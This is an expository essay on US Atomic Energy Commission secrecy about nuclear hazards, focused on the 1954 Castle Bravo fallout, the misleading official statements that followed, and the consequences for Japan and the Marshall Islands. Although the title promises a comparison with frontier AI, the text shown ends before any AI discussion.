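# Official secrecy about nuclear hazards, what followed its exposure, and the case of frontier AI

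## What could the government keep secret about nuclear hazards?

From 1947 to early 1975, a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), built the nuclear weapons of the United States, funded most of the country's research on reactors and radiation, and had a large say in how much of that research the public could see. In 1954 the government concealed much of what it knew about the fallout from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. In 1965 the AEC declined to publish an updated study of how bad a reactor accident could be. Both episodes later became public, and they bear on whether secrecy about a danger makes it harder for outsiders to check how well anyone is managing it, a question the government now faces over frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time).

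### Fallout and meltdown

The dangers of nuclear bombs and reactors both begin with fission. When the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom splits, it releases energy and leaves smaller nuclei called fission products. Most of these are radioactive, some for seconds and some for many thousands of years. A bomb makes fission products almost instantly and scatters them, while a reactor makes them slowly and holds them inside its fuel.

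Fallout is the radioactive material that settles to the ground after a nuclear explosion. If the bomb explodes near the surface, the fireball sucks up soil or coral, and fission products stick to this debris as it cools. The heavier grains fall within hours, mostly downwind, where they can expose people to a dangerous dose of radiation. The finest particles can stay aloft for months or years and spread very thinly over much of the world.

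Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat, at roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and still around half a percent after a day. Without cooling, that heat can melt the fuel, an accident called a meltdown. Melted fuel harms nobody outside the plant so long as the reactor vessel and the building around it hold. If they fail, fission products can escape into the air and water. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, described this escape as the principal danger of nuclear power to the public.

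A larger reactor holds more of this material because each fission yields about the same amount of energy, so more power requires more fissions. One watt takes about 31 billion fissions a second, and six times the power means six times the fission products every second. The stock of a short-lived product such as iodine-131, half of which decays every eight days, levels off once decay keeps pace with production, at an amount proportional to the reactor's power. Cesium-137, with a half-life of about 30 years, keeps accumulating for as long as the fuel stays in use. A reactor running at higher power also produces more heat after shutdown. In 1961, Walker notes, the reactors running or on order in the United States were mostly small experimental models, so an estimate of the worst accident made for them could not simply carry over to the larger plants that followed.

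### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee

Congress created the AEC through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave civilians control of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, decided policy by majority vote, and a general manager ran the staff. In 1952 the AEC employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, the University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and a group of universities ran Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which worked on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Contractors had to agree in writing not to let anyone see secret atomic data until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Many of the country's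 experts on nuclear hazards therefore drew AEC money and needed AEC permission to do their jobs.

In its first years, the agency's work was overwhelmingly military. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) describes a three-billion-dollar expansion of weapons production during the Korean War, when civilian power was a small part of the agency's work. That changed with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors under license and gave them much more technical data. The act's backers worried about future fuel shortages and, more urgently, about the Soviet Union getting ahead in a technology with great propaganda value.

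The 1954 Act left the AEC responsible for making and testing weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from commercial nuclear power. The second and third duties conflicted from the start. According to Walker, the first regulations aimed to protect health and safety without being so burdensome that they would scare off private investment. Investors were already nervous, and a General Electric executive had told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful the industry was. An official estimate of the worst that a reactor could do was therefore both a safety document and bad publicity for a product that the AEC had a legal duty to promote. The licensing rules did not cover the agency's own weapons plants.

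Congress oversaw atomic energy through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. All legislation on atomic energy went to it, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It also saw secret data that other committees could not get, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence. Senator Stuart Symington spent eighteen years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had, and found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. The committee was a strong overseer and often fought the AEC, but its members were committed to nuclear power, and their usual complaint about safety rules was that they slowed the industry down. A member of Congress who suspected the rules were too weak had no other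 committee with the access to find out.

### Restricted Data

Most government secrets in the United States rest on executive orders, which are presidents' instructions to their agencies, but nuclear secrets rest on a statute. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor are the only American laws to have set up a program for restricting information. They created a category called Restricted Data, which in 1946 covered "all data concerning" the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. This definition did not distinguish information about how a reactor works from information about the harm it does when it fails.

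The first draft, from Senator Brien McMahon, was narrower. It left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, news of Soviet atomic espionage broke in early 1946, and the final text controlled both.

Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information in two ways. First, information classified under an executive order becomes secret when an authorized official decides that it meets the criteria, whereas anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody first writes it down or works it out. Such information is called "born secret" (Quist's term is "born classified"), and the government's role is to decide whether to release it. Second, the government need not own the information or have paid for it. A physicist working alone could in principle produce Restricted Data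 without having the clearance to keep it.

Officials used this second power sparingly. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order against *The Progressive*, another magazine with a hydrogen bomb article, then dropped the case when much the same material appeared elsewhere. Quist knows of no other lawsuit against a private party that refused to comply. The criminal penalties ran up to death for passing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, but they were aimed at spies. A laboratory scientist probably worried more about losing the clearance that the job depended on.

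The 1954 Act kept the definition nearly intact but made data easier to release. Under the old law, the AEC could release data only if it could do so without "adversely affecting the common defense and security", which, read strictly, ruled out any harm at all. The new test was whether publication posed "undue risk", which left room for judgment. Congress also added "public understanding" to the official reasons for spreading technical information and told the AEC to keep reviewing what it could declassify. Large releases followed between 1955 and 1978, chiefly so that industry could build reactors and the United States could influence nuclear programs abroad. By the mid-1960s, then, the law was a much weaker reason for silence about civilian power plants than about bombs.

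Quist's most persuasive example in favor of secrecy predates the law. In 1940, American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Their program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

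Secrecy also did harm, and the scientists who had started it were among the first to say so. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had pushed hardest for withholding fission results, told the Senate in 1945 that strict separation between research groups had delayed the American bomb. He said that with open discussion, American scientists would have realized in the fall of 1940 that they could separate enough of the light form of uranium for a weapon. Instead, they learned this from the British in the middle of 1941. In the chapter *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, Quist writes that unnecessary secrecy about fallout in the 1950s and 1960s "probably contributed significantly" to the AEC's loss of credibility with the public.

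### Hazard information and design information

The graphite measurement and the fallout data are different kinds of secret. Graphite's behavior in a reactor is design information, which helps someone build a dangerous thing. The clearest example is the detailed plans of a nuclear warhead. The fallout data are hazard information, which concerns how likely a harm is, how large it could be and whom it could reach. An example is an estimate of the radiation dose in a town downwind of a test. A foreign weapons designer learns little from that estimate, but the town's residents could use it to decide whether to stay indoors.

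The early rules barely reflected the difference. Just before the AEC was created, a group of scientists known as the Tolman Committee drew up criteria for releasing the Manhattan Project's secrets. The criteria, reproduced in *Security Classification of Information*, gave eight grounds for release, including the advancement of science, the advancement of technology, and the fact that others already knew the information or could easily work it out. None of the eight was warning people about a danger. The three grounds against release were military security, the American position in international talks, and patents.

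Some information is both hazard information and design information. In the 1990s the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal agency that studies risks to workers, was investigating health problems at the gaseous diffusion plants. These plants enriched uranium by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers, and enriched uranium can be used in bombs. According to a *Proposal for Declassification of Certain Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Information* (1995), the investigation involved Restricted Data, but the institute's policy required it to work only with unclassified material. The proposal called it possible but "much less desirable" for the investigators to use the secret facts in coded form. Declassifying the facts would have let the health study proceed openly, but it would also have revealed something about enrichment to everyone else.

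Present law favors openness about hazards, within limits. After 1993 the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's secrets, adopted the policy that all environment, safety and health information is unclassified in principle, as the National Academies recorded. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in its August 2026 text, presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and forbids officials to use classification to delay information "bearing solely on" the environment or on public or worker health and safety. Because of the word "solely", that rule does not protect a fact about workers' health that also reveals how an enrichment plant runs.

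### Classifying, withholding and misleading

People often use "secrecy" for three different practices. An agency can classify information, which makes unauthorized disclosure punishable. It can withhold information without classifying it, for instance by leaving a report unfinished or not sending it out. It can also make misleading public statements, even about facts already in print.

The law tied classification to security, but officials did not always respect the limit. *Control of Information*, a summary of AEC policy, describes the agency as protecting critical information and obliged to make the rest public. Yet Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted a 1947 AEC memo instructing staff to stamp "secret" on documents about experiments with humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The memo concerned medical research,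 so it is not direct evidence about fallout or reactors, but it shows AEC officials using classification for a purpose unrelated to national security.

The newspaper got the memo from the president's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which spent the mid-1990s going through Cold War files. The committee also found that officials withheld unclassified information. Around 1950, participants in discussions of defense-related medical research were told that the material was not classified but that they should still keep it from the press and the public. Until the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, citizens had no general legal right to demand such records. ACHRE points out that even this law exempts drafts and other papers that precede a decision, so an agency that never finishes a report has a lawful ground for never releasing it. The AEC's 1965 reactor-accident study,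 which the agency left unpublished for eight years, is mainly an example of this kind of withholding.

The misleading statements ACHRE found ranged from partial truths to flat denials. The AEC denied engaging in human experiments while one of its divisions was publicly advertising the success of such research.

Outsiders have to fight classification, unfinished reports and false statements in different ways. A classified document can be released by an official, who must follow rules on declassification. There may be no such official or rules for a report that was never finished, and outsiders may not know to ask for it. Anyone with better evidence can challenge a false statement, but that evidence may be in a classified file or an unfinished report.

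A single program could also combine these practices. In the early 1950s government researchers collected human tissue, including the bones of stillborn infants, to measure how much fallout people were absorbing. They kept the work secret and used a cover story to obtain the samples, and some of those involved told themselves that a partial truth was not a deception. ACHRE found public relations recorded as a reason for the secrecy. It had more trouble finding a national security reason from the time, and the surviving participants it asked in 1995 had difficulty reconstructing one.

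## What did officials know and say about the fallout from Castle Bravo?

At 6:45 a.m. on 1 March 1954, an American task force set off a hydrogen bomb on the rim of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The test, code-named Bravo, was the first of six in a series called Castle. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), more than any other American explosion. Within hours, radioactive coral dust was falling on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

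*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) is a detailed technical history of the test. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, whose scientists designed the bomb, and Ristvet at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They wrote partly to rebut popular stories that blame the task force, so their criticisms of the task force deserve more trust than their defenses of it.

### Why the task force got it wrong

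Planners had expected a yield of about 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents from a nongovernmental research institute. The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces more fusion fuel when neutrons strike it. Scientists underestimated the energy this mixture would release, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The usual explanation is that they expected the rest of the lithium, the heavier lithium-7, to do very little, but it also produced fusion fuel. That explanation may be incomplete, because the government still classifies exactly how the scientists miscalculated.

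The designers had considered such a large explosion possible. On 18 February they sent the task force's scientific leaders an upper limit of around 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a smaller yield would not have spared the islands. A later Castle test of about 7 megatons produced a cloud that rose to 94,000 feet and spread to 45 miles wide in ten minutes.

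The more serious mistake was about where the debris would go. After the first large hydrogen bomb test, a 10.4-megaton explosion called Mike in 1952, researchers could account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. Many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of the atmosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. Bravo's planners therefore assumed that dangerous fallout would come from a 15-mile-wide column of debris beneath the stratosphere.

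The fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverized coral and carried it into the stratosphere. After ten minutes, the head of the cloud was 75 miles across and still growing. Many of the grains were too heavy to stay up, and they fell over a far larger area than anyone had planned for. Dropping the bomb from an aircraft would have kept most of the coral out of the cloud, but the scientists wanted measurements that required placing the bomb at the end of long pipes leading to an instrument bunker.

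Officials had some warning before Bravo. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the Mike cloud, reported possible fallout from its upper part. Planners treated this as academic because they expected such particles to take more than 12 hours to land. After Bravo an Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, claimed that planners would have stopped the shot if they had simply scaled up the fallout from a small Nevada test. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that a Navy laboratory had done that scaling months earlier, and its map showed the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area.

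That reply is convincing but incomplete. The task force relied on a bad theory, and there is no sign that it ignored a forecast of fallout on the islands. But the task force had also given up a precaution that did not depend on the theory. Before the Mike test, it had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For Castle, planners decided to avoid evacuations if they could, because the budget was tighter and Mike had seemed harmless.

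### Who received what dose

The roentgen is a unit of exposure to gamma rays, the penetrating radiation that fallout gives off. The task force allowed its own personnel 3.9 roentgens for the whole operation. The AEC later estimated that 500 roentgens over 36 hours would seriously threaten the lives of about half the people who received it. Kunkle and Ristvet report these estimates, mostly from 1954:

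| Place | People | Miles from the explosion | External dose (roentgens) | Last people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 125 | 130 | 53 hours after the explosion |
| Ailinginae (a fishing party from Rongelap) | 18 | 90 | 80 | 59 hours after |
| Rongerik (American servicemen) | 28 | 155 | 78 | 34 hours after |
| Utirik | 154 | 315 | 17 | 78 hours after |
| Ailuk | about 400 | 315 | 13 (projected) | no evacuation |

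These doses are external, so they leave out radiation from fallout that people swallowed or breathed in. When the 64 people from Rongelap arrived at Kwajalein, the American naval base to the south, 18 complained of nausea, loss of appetite, and itching and burning of the skin and eyes. Over the following weeks, people from Rongelap lost hair, their blood counts fell, and burns appeared, the worst on the tops of their feet. The burns took two to four weeks to show because the radiation had damaged the layer from which new skin grows.

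The people of Rongelap Atoll, whose village was on the southern side, could easily have received a much higher dose. The AEC estimated that the uninhabited northwestern side received 2,300 roentgens in the first 36 hours, enough to kill anyone who stayed in the open.

Kunkle and Ristvet criticize the decision not to evacuate the people of Ailuk. Two ships were available, the projected dose was more than three times the limit for task force personnel, and leaving on 4 March would have cut that dose by about two-thirds. Commanders judged that a dose of this size would cause no medical problems. Evacuation was also dangerous, as two raftloads of people had nearly overturned in the surf at Utirik.

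The *Lucky Dragon*, with 23 men aboard, was about 85 miles east of the explosion. The task force did not learn of the boat until after it returned to Japan on 14 March with a sick crew and radioactive ash on board. Later research put the crew's exposure at about 290 roentgens, according to the National Security Archive. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September, and the cause is disputed. American doctors blamed infections from the many transfusions that Japanese doctors had given him, while the archive describes a liver ailment that radiation may have made worse. The American doctors had an interest in the answer, but Kunkle and Ristvet note that two-thirds of the crew caught hepatitis, which transfusions can cause and radiation does not.

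### What an earlier evacuation would have saved

Fallout loses its strength quickly. If the dose rate one hour after an explosion is R, the rate after t hours is roughly R × t^−1.2. Adding up the rate from hour a, when the fallout arrives, to hour b, when people leave, gives the total dose:

dose = 5R × (a^−0.2 − b^−0.2)

If the fallout arrives at 5 hours and people leave at 50 hours, they receive a dose of 5R × (0.725 − 0.457), or 1.34R. If they leave at 15 hours, they receive 5R × (0.725 − 0.582), or 0.71R. Leaving 35 hours sooner avoids just under half the dose, because people receive so much of it soon after the fallout arrives.

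These times are close to what happened on Rongelap. People there noticed the powder about three to five hours after the explosion, and a destroyer evacuated them roughly 48 to 53 hours after it. The formula also gives a dose close to the official estimate of 130 roentgens. American monitors in the village measured 1.4 roentgens an hour at about 36 hours, which implies an R of about 102 roentgens an hour and a total dose of about 137 roentgens. If the islanders had left at 15 hours, their dose would have been about 73 roentgens.

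An automatic monitor on Rongerik, the next atoll to the east, first registered fallout at 1:18 in the afternoon and soon went off the top of its scale. The news reached the task force's command ship at about 4:00, but there was reason to doubt it because the monitors often broke down and a tracking aircraft had reported clean air near Rongerik. Nobody on the ship knew that the aircraft had changed course and never gone there. That evening the commanders asked for two survey flights, but both messages sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

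Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that by 9:00 that night, 14 hours after the explosion, the commanders had enough information to work out that Rongerik and probably Rongelap needed to be evacuated. They did not order the evacuation of Rongelap until the next afternoon, and the destroyer needed the night to get there. Evacuating Rongelap 15 hours after the explosion would have required a ship already waiting nearby. Evacuating it one day earlier than they did, at about 26 hours, would have been more realistic and would have avoided roughly a quarter of the dose.

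The delay alone does not prove secrecy. Doubts about an instrument, a mistaken aircraft report, jammed radio traffic and a shortage of ships explain most of it, and the servicemen on Rongerik also waited more than a day. The islanders' lack of information is harder to excuse. Shortly after midnight on the first night, the task force radioed the servicemen to stay inside metal buildings. The people of Rongelap got similar advice, along with instructions to wash, about 18 hours later, when monitors landed on the island. Nobody had told the Marshallese what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, stopped people from drinking the water on his own initiative.

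### What officials knew and what they told the public

The middle column below draws mainly on Kunkle and Ristvet and on the documents collected by the National Security Archive. The right-hand column gives the official public statements, or notes where there were none.

| Date | What officials knew | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 March 1954 | Radiation on four inhabited or occupied atolls is high enough to require evacuation. | Nothing about the exposures. |
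| 5 March | People from Rongelap have had headaches and nausea. | Nothing. The AEC drafts a statement in case reporters ask. |
| 8 March | The military formally sets up a medical study of people exposed to "significant" radiation. | Nothing. |
| 11 March | Evacuees have complained of burning skin and eyes. | They were exposed to "some radioactivity", and all are well. |
| 31 March | Burns, hair loss and low blood counts have appeared among the evacuees. | The islanders are "well and happy". The wind shifted. |
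| 2 April | A general tells the AEC's scientific advisers that heavy particles fell from the wide head of the cloud. | No correction. |
| 9 April | The task force tells AEC headquarters that the winds differed little from the forecast. | No correction. |
| 8 May | AEC doctors think it unwise to assume that all the fishermen will recover. | Nothing. Officials ask the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to keep the report quiet. |
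| 22 May | The evacuees are recovering, but doctors advise against further exposure for at least 12 years. | The task force commander gives the Associated Press an account of their condition and care. |
| February 1955 | The AEC has mapped the area of dangerous fallout. | The AEC publishes its size and doses, and again blames the wind. |

### The first press release

The AEC drafted a fairly candid statement within days. In *Draft AEC-DOD Statement*, Salisbury (1954), the agency's head of information, proposed telling reporters that some of the Rongelap people had suffered headache and nausea, that the symptoms had eased, and that doctors had not finished checking for radiation illness. Salisbury meant the text only as a reply to press inquiries, and it needed approval from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House.

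A Marine corporal on Kwajalein wrote home about an orange flash, a shaking barracks and two destroyers bringing in radiation victims. TIME's *The Atom* later printed the letters. On 11 March, the AEC said publicly that 28 Americans and 236 residents had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity" and moved "according to plan as a precautionary measure" during "routine atomic tests". It added that there were no burns and that everyone was reported well.

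In *Press Release*, Montgomery (1954) sent this text to task force units and ordered them to add nothing to it in "statements, letters, interviews or conversations". Montgomery also warned them that a Honolulu newspaper was offering $25 for the best report on a coming hydrogen bomb blast.

Most of the release was misleading. It called the test "routine," but the explosion was the largest the country had ever made. The task force had a plan of sorts, since it had picked out destroyers for use in an emergency, but it moved people in response to exposure, and "precautionary measure" suggests that it moved them beforehand. "Some radioactivity" was true but badly incomplete, since the people on Rongelap had received more than 30 times the limit for task force personnel.

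The claim that there were no burns was probably accurate on 11 March, because burns of this kind take weeks to appear. "All were reported well" is also barely defensible if the early nausea had passed. But the AEC had known about that nausea for six days and had removed it from its account. It also promised that the evacuees would go home after the tests. The people of Utirik returned in June, but those from Rongelap could not return until 1957.

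### Strauss's press conference

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, spoke to reporters on 31 March, just after visiting the Pacific. Strauss (1954), in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, began by saying he was releasing only the parts of his report to the president that would not compromise national security. He then gave the public its first substantial official description of fallout and how it forms, though several of his more specific claims were wrong.

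Strauss said that the *Lucky Dragon* "must have been well within the danger area", the zone around the test site that the government had told ships to avoid. This was false. The boat was about 25 miles outside the zone according to Kunkle and Ristvet, or 14 miles according to the National Security Archive. Strauss's own evidence also implied that the boat was outside. He relied on the skipper's report of hearing the explosion six minutes after seeing the flash. Sound travels a mile in about five seconds, so the boat would have been roughly 75 miles from the explosion. The eastern edge of the zone was only about 60 miles from the explosion, according to Kunkle and Ristvet's figures.

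His description of the zone as marking a hazard to shipping and aviation was also misleading. The government had set it up to stop foreign powers from learning the size of the explosions, and it had little to do with radiation. The main hazard to a ship inside it was American patrols, which had authority to sink intruders.

Strauss also blamed the fallout on the wind, which he said "failed to follow the predictions but shifted south". This explanation was false. The relevant winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error, and the islands were in danger because of the size of the cloud. Task force scientists had concluded this almost immediately.

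Strauss may have believed what he said that day. Kunkle and Ristvet point out that the AEC's scientific advisers were told on 31 March that heavy fallout had covered a strip only about 20 miles wide, which a small cloud and a change of wind could have explained. The Air Force weather officers were annoyed because his statement made their forecast look worse than it was, and the task force sent headquarters a correction on 9 April.

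Strauss's account of the victims is the hardest part to excuse. He said the 236 islanders "appeared to me to be well and happy" and that the only sick people among them were an elderly man with diabetes and an elderly woman with arthritis. By then many of the Rongelap people had visible injuries or abnormal blood counts. He had several sources of information. The task force commander had interviewed evacuees and medical officers on 5 March and written to AEC headquarters the next day (Joint Task Force Seven, 1954). On 18 March, Snapp sent the commissioners a letter from the commander (Snapp, 1954, *Evacuation of Natives*). Strauss had also seen the patients in person the week before. Calling them well was at best seriously misleading, and saying that the task force had "promptly" evacuated them left out the two to three days they had spent in the fallout.

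Strauss said the fishermen's skin lesions were thought to be due to the chemical activity of the coral "rather than to radioactivity". This was also false. The same dust burned the islanders, and Kunkle and Ristvet attribute those burns to beta particles, which are electrons emitted by radioactive atoms. In a second copy of Strauss's statement, the passage on skin lesions and the lines about the two elderly patients appear crossed out. It is unclear who crossed them out or when.

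His assurance about fish was incomplete and soon out of date. He cited American inspectors who had found no radioactive fish in shipments from the Pacific. In July a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo for the time being.

Strauss was right to reject as "utterly false" the suggestion that the task force had exposed the islanders on purpose. Kunkle and Ristvet went through successive versions of the Castle research program and found no human or animal study planned when the bomb went off. The military proposed the study of the evacuees on 5 March, after the accident. In his prepared statement, however, Strauss mentioned only medical supervision and observation, so his audience did not learn that the patients had also become research subjects.

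Strauss played down the harm that the hydrogen bomb had already done, but when reporters asked him the same day how powerful such a bomb could be, he said that one could be made large enough to "take out a city".

### What the ash could reveal

The Japanese doctors treating the fishermen wanted to know what was in the ash, because different radioactive elements affect the body differently. Iodine, for example, collects in the thyroid gland, and strontium in bone. American specialists refused to tell them, for security reasons. Merril Eisenbud, the AEC official who went to Japan to investigate, complained about the uncooperative atmosphere there but left this refusal out of the report.

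The security concern was real, because it was very difficult to describe the danger fully without revealing something about the bomb. An analysis of the ash that helped a doctor assess the hazard could also help a weapons scientist work out the design. Japanese chemists analyzed the ash themselves and found, among other substances, uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons, of the kind that fusion produces, knock a neutron out of ordinary uranium. Finding a lot of it suggested that the bomb's fusion fuel had been surrounded with ordinary uranium, which then split and added to the explosion. The splitting uranium also created fission products, which explained why there was so much fallout.

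Still, secrecy about the ash could achieve little. Other countries could collect the finest debris as it drifted over them, which is how the United States had detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Japan also had no atomic secrecy law, as its Foreign Ministry explained to the American embassy, and details of the ash's composition became public there. The embassy called the Japanese attitude to security "irresponsible". By then the American refusal kept little secret, but it still deprived doctors of help.

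Outsiders could learn a good deal about the danger without chemical analysis. Soon after the *Lucky Dragon* docked, the radiation on board measured 0.045 roentgens an hour. If this was two weeks after the explosion and the ash had arrived at about four hours, the decay rule gives a dose of roughly 108 roentgens for anyone who stayed aboard throughout. Kunkle and Ristvet calculate 100 from the same reading. Both figures understate the crew's exposure because most of the ash had washed off early in the voyage, but they are high enough to show that one bomb could endanger people 85 miles away.

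Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, reasoned this way from published facts. In November 1954, three months before the AEC published its own figures, he warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that fallout from a hydrogen bomb could threaten people far beyond its blast.

Lapp also made mistakes. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, he assumed in a later book about the *Lucky Dragon* that the danger area was the region where the task force expected significant fallout. This was a natural conclusion, because Strauss had publicly described the area as a hazard zone. As an outsider, Lapp could establish that the danger was large, but the measurements needed to map it were in government files.

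### The report of February 1955

The AEC released many of those measurements almost a year after the test. In *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, Strauss (1955) presented a report acknowledging that some of its contents had been classified until then. Fallout from Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival could have depended on leaving quickly or taking shelter. In a belt about 140 miles long and up to 20 miles wide, it would have seriously threatened the lives of nearly everyone who took no precautions.

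The practical advice was good. The first floor of a wooden house would cut the radiation by half, and a basement would cut it to about a tenth. People should treat any dust that fell within a few hours of an explosion as radioactive, wash it off and change their clothes.

None of this required the AEC to explain how the bomb worked, although an expert could have used the doses and the area to estimate how much of the explosion came from fission. The AEC could probably have given a less detailed warning much earlier. The government had its own reasons to want one, since American cities faced the same danger in a war. In 1954 it already had a model that laid Bravo's fallout over the northeastern United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024).

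The report was far more honest than the statements of the previous March, but it was still incomplete. The AEC reassured Americans that all the nuclear tests so far had given them about as much radiation as one chest X-ray, but this was a US average that did not include the Marshallese. It also described its casualty figures as "extreme estimates" because they assumed that people would stay outdoors for 36 hours and take no precautions. On Rongelap, the first official advice to wash and stay indoors had arrived about 36 hours after the explosion.

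The AEC again gave an "unexpected shift" in the high-altitude winds as the cause. An Air Force group still defended a version of this theory in 1955, so the agency could have found experts to support it. But it presented the shift as fact, ten months after the task force had told its headquarters that the forecast had been nearly right.

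## What followed when the secrecy about fallout was exposed?

Evidence against the official account of Bravo emerged slowly. Japan learned about the fallout in March 1954, when the *Lucky Dragon* docked, and Americans got many of the figures in February 1955. People downwind of the AEC's other test site, in Nevada, waited until 1979 to see some of the records about fallout there. Anger followed, but secrecy was not the only cause. Fallout had injured people, spoiled food and made land unsafe, and candor would not have undone that. One way to separate the effects of secrecy from those of fallout is to ask what would still have happened if officials had promptly told the public everything they knew about the danger.

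### Japan

Tuna from the *Lucky Dragon* reached Japanese markets and caused a panic. Tokyo's fish market sold very little for weeks, according to a 2017 account of the test by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The United States then enlarged the danger area around the test site from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles, which shut fishermen out of more of the Pacific. Most of this economic damage came from the contamination itself. Secrecy may have helped put the boat in the fallout, because the United States had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific in 1954, and the crew had no warning of this one.

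Secrecy did more harm to relations between the two governments. Japanese doctors publicly asked how to remove radioactive strontium from the fishermen's bone marrow. According to the National Security Archive, angry American embassy officials demanded that Tokyo correct the doctors' statements, which suggested that the United States had not fully cooperated. The suggestion was fair, since American specialists had refused to tell the doctors what was in the ash. The embassy also asked whether the fishermen had communist connections, and the Foreign Ministry found none.

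The two governments treated compensation as a political problem. In mid-1954 Drumright told the secretary of state, in *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident*, that the embassy had suggested $150,000 and that Japan put its losses at slightly over $7 million. About $800,000 of Japan's figure was direct damage, and the rest was lost profits, depressed prices and government spending.

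On 4 January 1955 the United States agreed to pay $2 million "ex gratia", as a gesture rather than a legal obligation, in full settlement of all Japanese claims from the 1954 tests. The diplomatic notes, which McCool circulated to the AEC's commissioners in *Compensation to the Japanese Government*, avoided the question of legal liability. Japanese officials thought the United States was liable and had asked to drop that wording, but the Americans considered it essential. At least three-quarters of the money went to the tuna industry, and the fishermen received about $5,500 each on average. Japan would have had a claim even if the AEC had been fully open, but fear of bad publicity made the American ambassador keen to settle.

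Japan's anti-nuclear movement grew quickly. In May 1954 residents of the Tokyo district of Suginami began a petition against atomic and hydrogen bombs. By August 1955, when Hiroshima hosted the first world conference against these weapons, organizers had collected more than 30 million signatures in a country of about 89 million people. The movement would probably have grown without the American evasions, because Japan had already suffered two atomic bombings and its newspapers could report freely on the sick fishermen and the radioactive fish. But the evasions gave people another reason to distrust American assurances.

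### The Marshall Islands

On 20 April 1954 Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests near their islands. If that was impossible, they wanted the United States to take every precaution, teach people how to protect themselves and pay for their losses. The AEC and the State Department prepared a reply that called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but also claimed there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health. By late May, doctors were advising against any further exposure for years.

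The islanders petitioned mainly because of the harm they had seen for themselves, but their request for safety instruction was also a response to official silence. The United States kept testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958.

Strauss hoped that the people of Rongelap could go home by May 1955. That April, American officials discussed letting them return if they stayed on the southern islands and did not eat too many shellfish. In May the deputy high commissioner for the territory decided that the atoll was still dangerous and would need another year. Official assurances encouraged the people to return in 1957 and live on islands that were still seriously contaminated. In 1985 more than 300 of them left again, on a Greenpeace ship, because they no longer thought Rongelap was safe.

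The most serious medical finding took about ten years to emerge. In October 1965, an AEC official told the Joint Committee that 11 of the 82 exposed people from Rongelap had definite thyroid abnormalities and another five had questionable ones (English, 1965). Doctors had found no thyroid nodules in an unexposed comparison group. The most likely cause was radioactive iodine, which people had taken in with food, water and dust. An early warning about food and water could have reduced this dose, but officials had prepared none. The disease therefore resulted more from the exposure and poor preparation than from the cover-up.

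The research on the evacuees was a separate grievance, and even good medical care would not have excused how it was done. According to the historian April Brown, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the researchers did not ask for the islanders' consent or tell them they were being studied, and rarely had a translator present.

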